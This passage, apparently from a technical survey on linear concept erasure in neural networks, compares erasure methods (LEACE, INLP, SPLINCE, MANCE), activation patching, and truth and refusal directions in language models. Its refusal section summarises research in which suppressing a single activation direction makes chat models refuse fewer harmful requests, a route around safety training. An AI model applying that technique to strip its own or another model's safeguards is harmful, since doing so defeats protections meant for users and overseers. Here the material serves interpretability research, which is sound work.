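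The second control gave the correct value of the erased property back to the model. If erasure has removed only that property, performance should recover. In all three cases, it recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP. Mean projection and LEACE gave very similar results, so the study recommends starting with mean projection because it is more efficient.

The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems important. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, as expected for 18 classes, and had its largest effect at layer 11. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of the model's 768, and had their largest effect at layer 6. Even then, a classifier could predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common category. The INLP result is weak evidence that layer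 6 matters most for part of speech, since deleting so many dimensions could harm the model in many other ways.

They then erased part of speech at every layer of several larger models, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers in order, so that each one used activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. The comparison method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), is an orthogonal projection that is equivalent to mean projection for two-class concepts. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

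| Condition | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the part-of-speech directions matter in these models. How much they matter is less clear, because SAL caused far more harm than LEACE even though both guard the same concept. Some of the extra harm may have come from the SAL version's lack of a constant term, which meant it also shifted the average activation.

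Even LEACE probably damaged more than the part-of-speech information in Pythia-12B. The last row of the table shows the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least this well, but Pythia-12B's loss was higher. Its later layers may have received activations unlike any in training.

The large gap between LEACE and SAL seems to conflict with the similar results for LEACE and mean projection in the 2025 comparison. The gap may arise because scrubbing intervenes at every layer, so small differences between erasers can accumulate.

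### What can still read a linearly guarded concept?

Linear guardedness limits how low a linear probe's loss can go, but not how accurate the probe can be. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance when the class means are equal. For example, suppose 99 of 100 examples with a concept have a score of 1 and the last has −99, while all 100 examples without the concept have 0. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99.5% of the examples correctly. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because the loss from the outlier would outweigh the gains on the other 99.

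Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each class mean with a Tukey median, a multidimensional median that outliers affect much less. They prove that every linear classifier then makes at least a certain number of errors. This guaranteed minimum is small in high dimensions, only three errors with 10,000 examples per class and d = 4096. Computing the Tukey median in high dimensions also takes so much computation that they recommend using the mean in practice.

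Nonlinear classifiers are a more serious problem. Suppose half the examples with a concept lie at 1 and half at −1, while all examples without it lie at 0. The class means are equal, but squaring the activations separates the classes perfectly.

The GloVe experiments show that nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender after linear erasure. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear accuracy to 49.3%, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Accuracy after mean projection was 81.6%, so the extra directions INLP removed gave no better protection against nonlinear classifiers. After RLACE, nonlinear classifiers had over 90% accuracy.

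Other methods also try to block nonlinear classifiers. *MANCE* (2026) adds a nonlinear eraser on top of LEACE. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger train a projection to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, not just the mean. In one version, they first apply an orthogonal form of LEACE because their training objective does not explicitly make the means equal. Matching whole distributions can require removing many more dimensions, so the researcher must choose how much other information to give up.

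Belrose and colleagues conjecture that any method that blocks every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept will also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method could not find it without breaking the encryption.

A transformer's layers are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a concept after LEACE has made it undetectable by any logistic regression. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after linear erasure, amnesic probing therefore can't rule out that the model uses the concept in a nonlinear form.

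## What does removing one concept do to correlated concepts?

If two concepts are correlated in the data used to fit an eraser, erasing one also removes part of the other. The erasure guarantee depends on that correlation too, so a linear probe may recover the erased concept in data where the two occur together at a different rate.

### Erasing one of two correlated concepts

In the earlier example, concepts A and B have perpendicular axes and a label correlation of 0.6. The difference in means points along (1, 0.6) for A and (0.6, 1) for B, and the cosine between these directions is 0.88. Projecting out A's difference in means removes 78% of the squared length of B's difference in means. It also removes 26% of the squared length of B's own axis, (0, 1), even though that axis is perpendicular to A's.

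All the examples then lie on one line. If a and b are the values of the two concepts (1 or −1), an example's position on the line is proportional to b − 0.6a:

| Example | Share of the correlated data | b − 0.6a |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 0.4 |
| Only A | 10% | −1.6 |
| Only B | 10% | 1.6 |
| Neither | 40% | −0.4 |

Four fifths of the examples with A are at 0.4 and one fifth are at −1.6, so their mean is 0. The mean of the examples without A is also 0, so A is linearly guarded.

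B is still readable, because the position is positive whenever B is present. But 80% of the examples are now only 0.34 from the boundary between the classes, instead of 1. If each coordinate of the original activations had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe's accuracy on B would fall from about 98% to 80%.

If we apply the same projection to balanced data, with 25% of the examples in each row, the mean of b − 0.6a is −0.6 for examples with A and 0.6 for those without it. A threshold at −1 predicts whether an example has A with 75% accuracy. A is readable again because the projection left 26% of the squared length of A's own axis, (1, 0).

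LEACE has the same problem. It sets the first coordinate to 0 and the second to b − 0.6a, which clears A's axis but adds information about A to B's coordinate.

In general, if we fit mean projection on data with a label correlation of r and apply it to data with a correlation of s, the distance between A's class means is

2|s − r| / √(1 + r²)

This is zero only when s = r. To guard A on both the correlated and the balanced data, an eraser would have to map both (1, 0.6) and (1, 0) to zero, which would erase the whole two-dimensional space. An erasure guarantee therefore holds only for distributions whose class means differ in the same direction as in the data used to fit the eraser.

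### Removing probe weights can fail in favourable conditions

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies methods that use a trained probe to decide what to remove. It assumes that separate coordinates encode the concept (such as gender) and the model's main task (such as predicting profession), and that the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify the concept correctly in every example. These conditions should make the decision easy, because the probe can't improve its accuracy by using the main-task coordinates.

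"Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection" (Kumar et al., 2022) proves that a probe trained to detect a concept may use the main-task coordinates even when the concept's own coordinates are enough to separate the classes. The proof covers max-margin classifiers, which maximise the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution when the classes are separable. If the main-task coordinates also separate the examples nearest to the boundary, the classifier can increase its margin by giving those coordinates some weight.

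Suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept and the second encodes the main task. The examples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe along (1, 0) classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe along (1, 1) does too, but with a larger margin of 1.41, so training favours it.

Projecting out (1, 1) changes the second coordinate from b to (b − a)/2. The output of a main-task classifier that uses only this coordinate therefore depends on the concept, which it didn't before the projection. Mean projection would avoid this error because the difference in means here points along (1, 0).

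According to the paper's theorem about INLP, the first projection can mix the concept into the main-task coordinates, as in the example, or damage those coordinates without affecting the concept. Later projections cannot repair the damage, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the activations. This last result is less surprising, since removing new directions indefinitely would eventually delete everything, so the practical question is whether a researcher can stop before that happens.

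### What happened to classifiers that ignored the concept

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept being removed. They trained each classifier on examples with only one value of the concept, so learning the concept would not help with the training task. A good erasure method should barely affect such a classifier.

| Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
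| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Does a synthetic sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

The INLP experiments also varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the data. Agreement of 50% means no correlation, and the example with A and B has 80% agreement. Whenever the labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and both tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. On the synthetic sentences, accuracy fell to 50% even without a correlation, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

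Stopping INLP early can make the classifier depend on the concept more than it did originally. With 80% agreement on the synthetic sentences, accuracy began to fall after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did originally.

This is strong evidence against using INLP for amnesic probing when labels are correlated. A researcher would see accuracy on the main task fall and wrongly conclude that the model had used the concept. The classifiers' weights stayed fixed in these tests, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the activations had lost the task information. But amnesic probing also keeps the model's weights fixed, so it would give the same false result.

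The paper reports similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the main classifier and a probe together and adjusts the activations to help the classifier and hinder the probe. It measures how much a classifier relies on the concept by comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier trained to ignore the concept, using examples in which the usual correlation is reversed. Adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation words, but substantial reliance remained, and it made no significant difference on the other three datasets.

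The probe's accuracy could not reveal this failure. If the concept and main-task labels agree in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from the main-task features alone, even when the activations contain nothing else about it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the concept.

### Why zero remaining information is too strict

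One might instead require the remaining activations to contain no information about the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this requirement would delete everything. Suppose a model stores a verb's number (singular or plural) along one axis and its lemma, or dictionary form, along another, and the only verbs in the model's text are "goes" (70%) and "walk" (30%).

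Projecting out the number axis, the obvious way to erase number, leaves number fully recoverable from the lemma, because "go" is always singular and "walk" is always plural. The remaining axis still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. The only projection that reduces this to zero also deletes the lemma.

Their alternative criterion breaks the correlation before measuring the information:

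1. Split each activation into a part in the proposed concept subspace and a part perpendicular to it.
2. Combine the two kinds of part independently, including pairs that never occur together in the model's text.
3. Find which words the model would predict from the combined activations, and measure how much the perpendicular part reveals about their number.

In the example, this pairs each lemma with the singular part 70% of the time and the plural part 30% of the time. The lemma then carries no information about number, so projecting out the number axis counts as complete erasure. By the same reasoning, projecting out (1, 0) would be the right way to erase A in the two-concept example. That projection would not satisfy linear guardedness, because the remaining coordinate, b, still predicts A correctly in 80% of the correlated examples.

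Guerner and colleagues require the part of the activation perpendicular to the concept subspace to contain little information about the concept. Deleting the whole activation would achieve this, so they also require the concept subspace to preserve all the information about the concept and to contain little else. The perpendicular part should preserve the information unrelated to the concept.

By these measures, LEACE found a one-dimensional subspace that contained much of the information about English verb number, and removing that subspace left other information relatively intact. The researchers could also use one dimension to control whether two language models generated singular or plural verbs, but the same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

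This criterion is closer to what researchers usually mean by removing only one concept. However, it relies on the model's predictions for artificial activations, which may be unlike any the model normally produces. A poor score could therefore mean either that the subspace is wrong or that the model handles unfamiliar combinations badly.

### Preserving a chosen concept with SPLINCE

SPLINCE, also called SPLICE, is a method by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters for erasing one concept while protecting another. It chooses a matrix P that meets two constraints:

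P × Cov(x, z) = 0 and P × Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

Here x is the activation, z is the label of the concept to erase and y is the label to protect. The first constraint is the usual condition for linear guardedness. The second keeps the covariance between x and y unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least. A solution exists only if the covariance of x with z and the covariance of x with y point in different directions.

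For the two-concept example, P must map (1, 0.6) to zero and leave (0.6, 1) unchanged. The result can be compared with the other methods:

| Method | A and B | Only A | Only B | Neither | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| Mean projection | (−0.18, 0.29) | (0.71, −1.18) | (−0.71, 1.18) | (0.18, −0.29) | 1.53 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.4) | (0, −1.6) | (0, 1.6) | (0, −0.4) | 1.36 |
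| SPLINCE | (0.38, 0.63) | (−1.5, −2.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (−0.38, −0.63) | 2.13 |

SPLINCE preserves B's difference in means by stretching what remains after erasure. Examples with only one of the two concepts end up far outside the original range, and the mean squared change is 56% higher than with LEACE. The stretch is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), so it grows without limit as the label correlation r approaches 1.

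SPLINCE does not recover any information that LEACE loses. In the table, both methods keep only the value of b − 0.6a. The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE, like the choice between LEACE and mean projection, therefore matters only when the refitted model is regularised or the model's weights stay fixed.

Holstege and colleagues tested the first case by erasing gender from biographies while protecting the label "professor", and by erasing language from online comments while protecting toxicity. They refitted a regularised classifier and tested it on data without the correlation. When the training correlation was strong, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the worst-performing group.

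The researchers tested the second case on prompts about professions in three Llama models. Some professions, such as plumber, are stereotypically associated with one gender, while words such as "waitress" specify a person's factual gender. The researchers erased the stereotype score from the final layer and protected the factual score. They then measured how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the model's odds of continuing with "he" rather than "she", where a multiplier of 1 means no effect.

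All three methods reduced the multiplier for stereotypes from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88. The multipliers for factual gender differed much more:

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than the other methods in every model, but it made the effect much stronger in both Llama 2 models and weaker in Llama 3.

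The increases may follow from the covariance constraint. In the two-concept example, suppose a model with fixed weights uses only the second coordinate. Its output is b before erasure and 1.56b − 0.94a after SPLINCE. The output's covariance with B is unchanged, but the output now depends more on B and also depends negatively on A. The stereotype multipliers below 1 show a similar reversal. Preserving a covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve how much a model uses a concept.

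Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort activations and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. They also have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE. Its main practical limit is that the researcher must name and label the concept to protect, and it doesn't guarantee that other correlated concepts are protected.

### Testing related and unrelated concepts separately

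A researcher who checks only unrelated concepts can easily miss an eraser's side effects, so good results on those concepts may be weak evidence that the eraser is precise. In the two-concept example, erasing A removes about 1% of the squared length of B's difference in means when the label correlation is 0.05, and 95% when it is 0.8.

*MANCE* erased each of the 40 labelled attributes in the CelebA photographs in turn, and measured the average change in accuracy on the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated attributes included wearing lipstick and heavy makeup, and the least correlated included narrow eyes and straight hair.

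The table gives the number of erased attributes for which average accuracy on the other five fell by no more than one percentage point. *MANCE* repeatedly makes small changes to the activations to reduce a nonlinear probe's ability to read the attribute, moving them only along directions in which similar activations naturally vary. The version in the table begins with LEACE and a second linear step. Obliviator is another nonlinear eraser.

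| Method | Least correlated attributes | Most correlated attributes |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| *MANCE*, full version | 39 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Obliviator | 15 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The first column alone would make LEACE seem almost free of side effects. The test used only 300 images per attribute, so a one-point limit is imprecise for any single attribute, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between 39 and 20. Most of the side effects were small, and with a three-point limit LEACE passed for 37 of the 40 attributes even when tested on the attributes most correlated with the removed one.

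Testing an erasure method on unrelated attributes is misleading because erasing an attribute has little effect on them, even when it badly damages related ones. *MANCE* instead argues that a method which destroyed the whole representation would pass this test. That is generally wrong, because a probe could no longer read the unrelated attributes either. Its accuracy would stay high only for attributes so common or rare that always guessing the majority class is nearly as accurate.

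However, accuracy on related attributes can drop even when the eraser removes only the target concept. A probe for lipstick may partly rely on whether the person looks male, since the two are correlated in the photographs. Removing that information then lowers the probe's accuracy, even if everything about lips is left intact. Testing on photographs in which the attributes are uncorrelated would help distinguish this effect from a loss of information about lipstick itself.

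### Removing one of several overlapping directions

Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose the directions for "angry" and "furious" have a cosine of 0.9. Projecting out "angry" leaves a component of "furious" that is 0.44 times as long as the original. If the two classes for "furious" were 10 standard deviations apart, they are now 4.4 apart, and a probe can still classify about 98.5% of the examples correctly. A model that can use either direction might therefore behave almost as before, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it does not use "angry".

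Removing the directions together as well as separately can avoid this error. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, did this in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. They computed vectors for six emotions from photographs of faces, then projected them out of the activations at the image positions, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The model had to label each face with one of the six emotions or as neutral. The study used photographs that the model had labelled correctly in an earlier run, so accuracy started near 100%.

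| Removed from the activations | RAF-DB photographs | AffectNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| One emotion vector, average of six tests | 94.6% | 90.2% |
| One random direction | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Span of all six emotion vectors | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Removing one vector lowered performance by 5 to 8 percentage points on average, while removing the span lowered it by 18 to 21, so the single-vector results understate how much the model relies on the whole set. The random controls suggest that these directions matter for recognising emotions. But a few random directions hold very little of the variance in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a stricter control would match the amount of variance removed with the emotion vectors.

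But the results do not show that the emotion vectors carry the same information. If they were redundant, the loss from removing them together should exceed the sum of the separate losses. Six times the average single-vector loss is about 28 points for RAF-DB and 50 for AffectNet, well above the actual losses from removing the span. The separate effects probably overlap, since removing one vector can also affect the recognition of other emotions.

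The model still recognised about four fifths of the faces after Xing and colleagues removed the span of the six vectors. They conclude that the vectors do not capture all the information that supports recognition. Some of that information may still have been linearly readable at the same layer, because the six vectors span at most five dimensions after centring, and making seven labels linearly unreadable can require removing six. Xing and colleagues had also projected directions of neutral variation out of the vectors, so the span may not have matched the differences between the class means.

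The model may also have copied some of the information to the text positions before the layer where the researchers intervened. This would fit their finding that adding emotion vectors at the image positions had a stronger effect in earlier layers. Repeating the removal at earlier layers and at all token positions would test this explanation.

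## When does the evidence show that one direction isolates one concept?

A direction isolates a concept if it represents that concept and no other. A direction that mixes several concepts can still succeed at classification, steering and erasure. Researchers get stronger evidence of isolation by varying the concept separately from its closest alternatives and checking that each direction affects only its own concept. Even then, the evidence covers only the alternatives they tested.

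### Many directions can separate the same classes

Two probes can both classify almost perfectly but respond very differently to other changes in the activations. Suppose the best possible probe separates the average scores of two balanced classes by six within-class standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, it classifies 99.9% of examples correctly. A second probe whose scores have a within-class correlation of 0.8 with the best probe's scores separates the averages by 4.8 standard deviations and classifies 99.2% correctly. Two probes as accurate as the second can have a within-class correlation as low as 0.28 with each other.

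Small samples make this worse. Khindkar and Povarova fitted a support vector machine to 10 harmful requests and 10 normal questions. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the difference in means between the same two kinds of prompt.

### Steering did not correct medical errors

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) found a similar ambiguity in a model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu sorted the wrong answers into factual errors, errors of logic and "overthinking", meaning wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of the ten attempts.

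Differences in means and trained probe weights identified the type of error about equally well, with accuracies of 51.5% and 51.2% against 33.3% for guessing. The differences in means for the three error types had an average pairwise cosine of 0.82. Liu reports cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 for the probe weights, but it is unclear from the main text whether these compare the weights with one another or with the differences in means. Either way, the two methods found different directions.

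Removing the three difference-in-means directions cut probe accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to compute them. When Liu computed the directions on one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Probes could therefore still identify the type of error from other directions.

Liu then tried to correct the errors by steering, but none of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering with the direction for each error type changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4), so this test alone can't rule out a small benefit. Adding the component shared by all three directions lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Steering refusals with the same code worked, so a bug is unlikely to explain these results.

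Timing may explain part of the failure. A probe reading the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 62.3% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), but a probe used before the answer began reached only 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The direction may therefore reflect the result of an error rather than its cause.

Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions changed it by an average of +0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. This is moderate evidence that the direction matters for answering questions, but it does not show that the direction represents overthinking. Liu notes that the model may need the direction to reason correctly. Successfully erasing a concept also does not show that the direction isolates it, because one projection can stop logistic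 regression from detecting any given two-class concept and may damage correlated concepts too.

### A patch can work through an unused pathway

Activation patching runs a model on two inputs and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. If the output changes as though the input had changed, researchers often conclude that they have found where the model stores the relevant information. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they replace the activation x with

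x + (v·x′ − v·x)v

where x′ is the activation from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed along a direction the model does not normally use.

The paper's simplest example is a network that copies a number to its output. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then outputs the third value plus twice the second. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

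The readout along the direction (1, 1, 0) is x, so this direction detects the input perfectly. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching along this direction from a run with an input of 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch gets information about the input from the first value and changes the output through the second, although the network uses neither to copy its input. Adding (1, 1, 0) to the hidden values also raises the output, so the direction would pass tests of both detection and steering.

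Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They trained one direction to control which name the model scored higher by changing its representation of the names' order. They did this inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that transforms each token's activation separately, and again in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead in score over the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

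| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the component that does not affect later computation. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output, so such components are easy to find there. Removing this part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying attention heads were most sensitive.

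Residual-stream directions are therefore less prone to this illusion, partly because every earlier update to a token's activation passes through the stream. But the stream has no exactly disconnected part to remove, because later components together read from all of it. Makelov and colleagues instead had to use the inputs of three attention heads that earlier work had identified as important for this task. A researcher studying honesty or warmth would rarely know which heads to use.

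### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include a disconnected part. They applied the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction Makelov and colleagues called faithful in the small network. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction therefore seems to fail the test.

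That result depends on scaling. The remaining vector has length 0.45, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. But (1, 1, 0) also passes, because removing the parts of each direction that don't affect the output leaves the same direction. The test can't distinguish the two in this network, which supports the reply's broader criticism. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the example's labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden values can exchange the directions' roles.

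Wu and colleagues add that the MLP patch in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% reduction is large for one component, because several components usually contribute to a prediction. The residual-stream direction changed the name in 74.8% of cases, so requiring a high success rate would also have distinguished the two directions here.

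The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as an explanation. A claim that a direction isolates one concept is about what the direction represents on ordinary inputs, so an effect that exists only because of the intervention does not support it. A pathway that the network does not use on those inputs is still a real property of the network and may be worth studying.

### From one refusal direction to harmfulness and refusal

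In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single residual-stream direction mediates refusal in chat models. Suppressing it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are strong evidence that the direction influences refusal. But they found the direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models usually refuse only the harmful ones, so the direction could also represent harmfulness.

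In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two concepts using harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. Activations mostly grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, but at the last token before the reply they mostly grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

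The two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the researchers report that activations had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. These figures compare activations with a direction, so they are a poor benchmark for the cosine between two directions. The two directions were also computed at different token positions, which could account for some of the separation. Computing both directions at both positions would help separate the effect of position from that of the concept.

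The behavioural evidence is better. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The researchers then asked whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction pushed Qwen2 towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally kept the answer at "No".

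The two directions had similar effects on ordinary requests and opposite effects on the inverted question, which is good evidence that they do different things. It doesn't show that either direction isolates one concept. Subtracting the refusal direction tended to change "No" to "Certainly" even for harmless requests, so that direction may represent negative replies in general.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, made a related comparison in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They computed the usual direction by subtracting the mean for answered harmless requests from the mean for refused harmful ones. They also computed directions in which harmfulness stayed the same and only refusal changed:

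| Direction | Cosine with the usual direction |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.10 |

The two directions in the table had a cosine of only 0.28. Estimates of each direction from repeated samples had cosines of 0.86 and 0.77, so noise cannot explain the difference. The usual direction seems to depend heavily on harmfulness, and there may be no single refusal direction that applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. But the harmless requests that models refuse often mention alarming subjects, so these comparisons probably don't isolate refusal either.

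The low cosine of 0.10 is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones just before the reply. The studies used different models and prompts, so either result may be less general than it appears.

### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues also computed directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same category had mean cosines of 0.956 to 0.990.

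The within-category cosines are somewhat inflated because the samples overlapped. Hate speech, for example, had only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14. But the overlap can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.5 and 0.95, so most of these directions are distinct.

The cosines between categories are weak evidence for a common refusal component, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of benign prompts. A shared reference can by itself produce cosines of about 0.5 between unrelated concepts, so the directions may be even more distinct than they look.

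Steering provides better evidence that the directions have something in common. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. Refusal rates this close to 100% would hide most differences, but the directions also looked similar at lower strengths. The direction for crime made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the benign ones. The direction for treating the model as a person produced rates of 100% and 66%, although it needed twice the strength of the crime direction.

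The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. In Gemma, the directions for treating the model as a person and for unsupported requests always led it to cite its own limitations, while the safety directions mostly led it to cite harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced safety reasons. Each result came from only 25 prompts.

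The researchers attribute the similar effects to shared features in a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few of many learned directions. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each of 11 categories, and 878 to 893 features appeared in every list, depending on the layer. This count may overstate the overlap. Only about 91 features are active at a typical token in the Gemma autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used, so a list of 1,000 could contain many features that were rarely or never active, and these could easily be the same in every category.

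### Two components 75 degrees apart

Khindkar and Povarova's directions for harmful requests and for questions about the model itself, described earlier, are about 75 degrees apart in Gemma-2-9B-IT. To test whether the two kinds of refusal had separate causes, the researchers suppressed autoencoder features associated with each direction and measured how often the model still refused:

| Suppressed features | Harmful requests | Questions about the model |
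|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each intervention mostly affected its own category, and suppressing random features had no effect. Showing isolation requires this kind of result, but the evidence is limited. Each cell came from only 10 to 20 prompts, and the intervention used sets of features, not the two fitted directions. In a later layer, suppressing the features associated with harmful requests affected both categories. The fall to 35% was also mostly a change in wording. Many formal refusals had become evasive answers, so a second measure, which scored how far the model complied, found no clear effect.

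Another experiment tested whether the harmful-request direction affected more than the decision to refuse. The researchers added this direction, the difference in means between harmful and normal prompts, while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. Adding a direction fitted to one kind of request can therefore also increase the language of refusal.

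The reverse intervention raised the use of phrases such as "language model" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe this effect as roughly ten times smaller than the forward one. The reported increases, 7.8 and 2.5, differ by a factor of about three and come from different word lists, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain.

### Truth in two dimensions

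Research on truth directions followed a similar course. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements in a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other reverses for negated statements. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally important, the activations look like this:

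| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A difference in means fitted only to affirmative statements points along (1, 1). This direction perfectly separates true affirmative statements from false ones but gives every negated statement a score of 0. If the second coordinate were twice as large, the direction would be (1, 2), and it would score true negated statements below false ones. Fitting to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives (1, 0), which separates true from false in both groups.

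The second coordinate is positive whenever the statement would be true with "not" removed. For example, it is positive for "Paris is not in France", which is false, because "Paris is in France" is true. The subspace can therefore be described as containing two concepts, the truth of the whole statement and the truth of its affirmative version, rather than one two-dimensional concept of truth. The geometry alone is equally consistent with both descriptions.

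The experiments by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues described earlier suggest that truth directions generalize to different degrees. A direction that works for both affirmative and negated facts may still do poorly at detecting lies.

### One direction, a cone or overlapping concepts?

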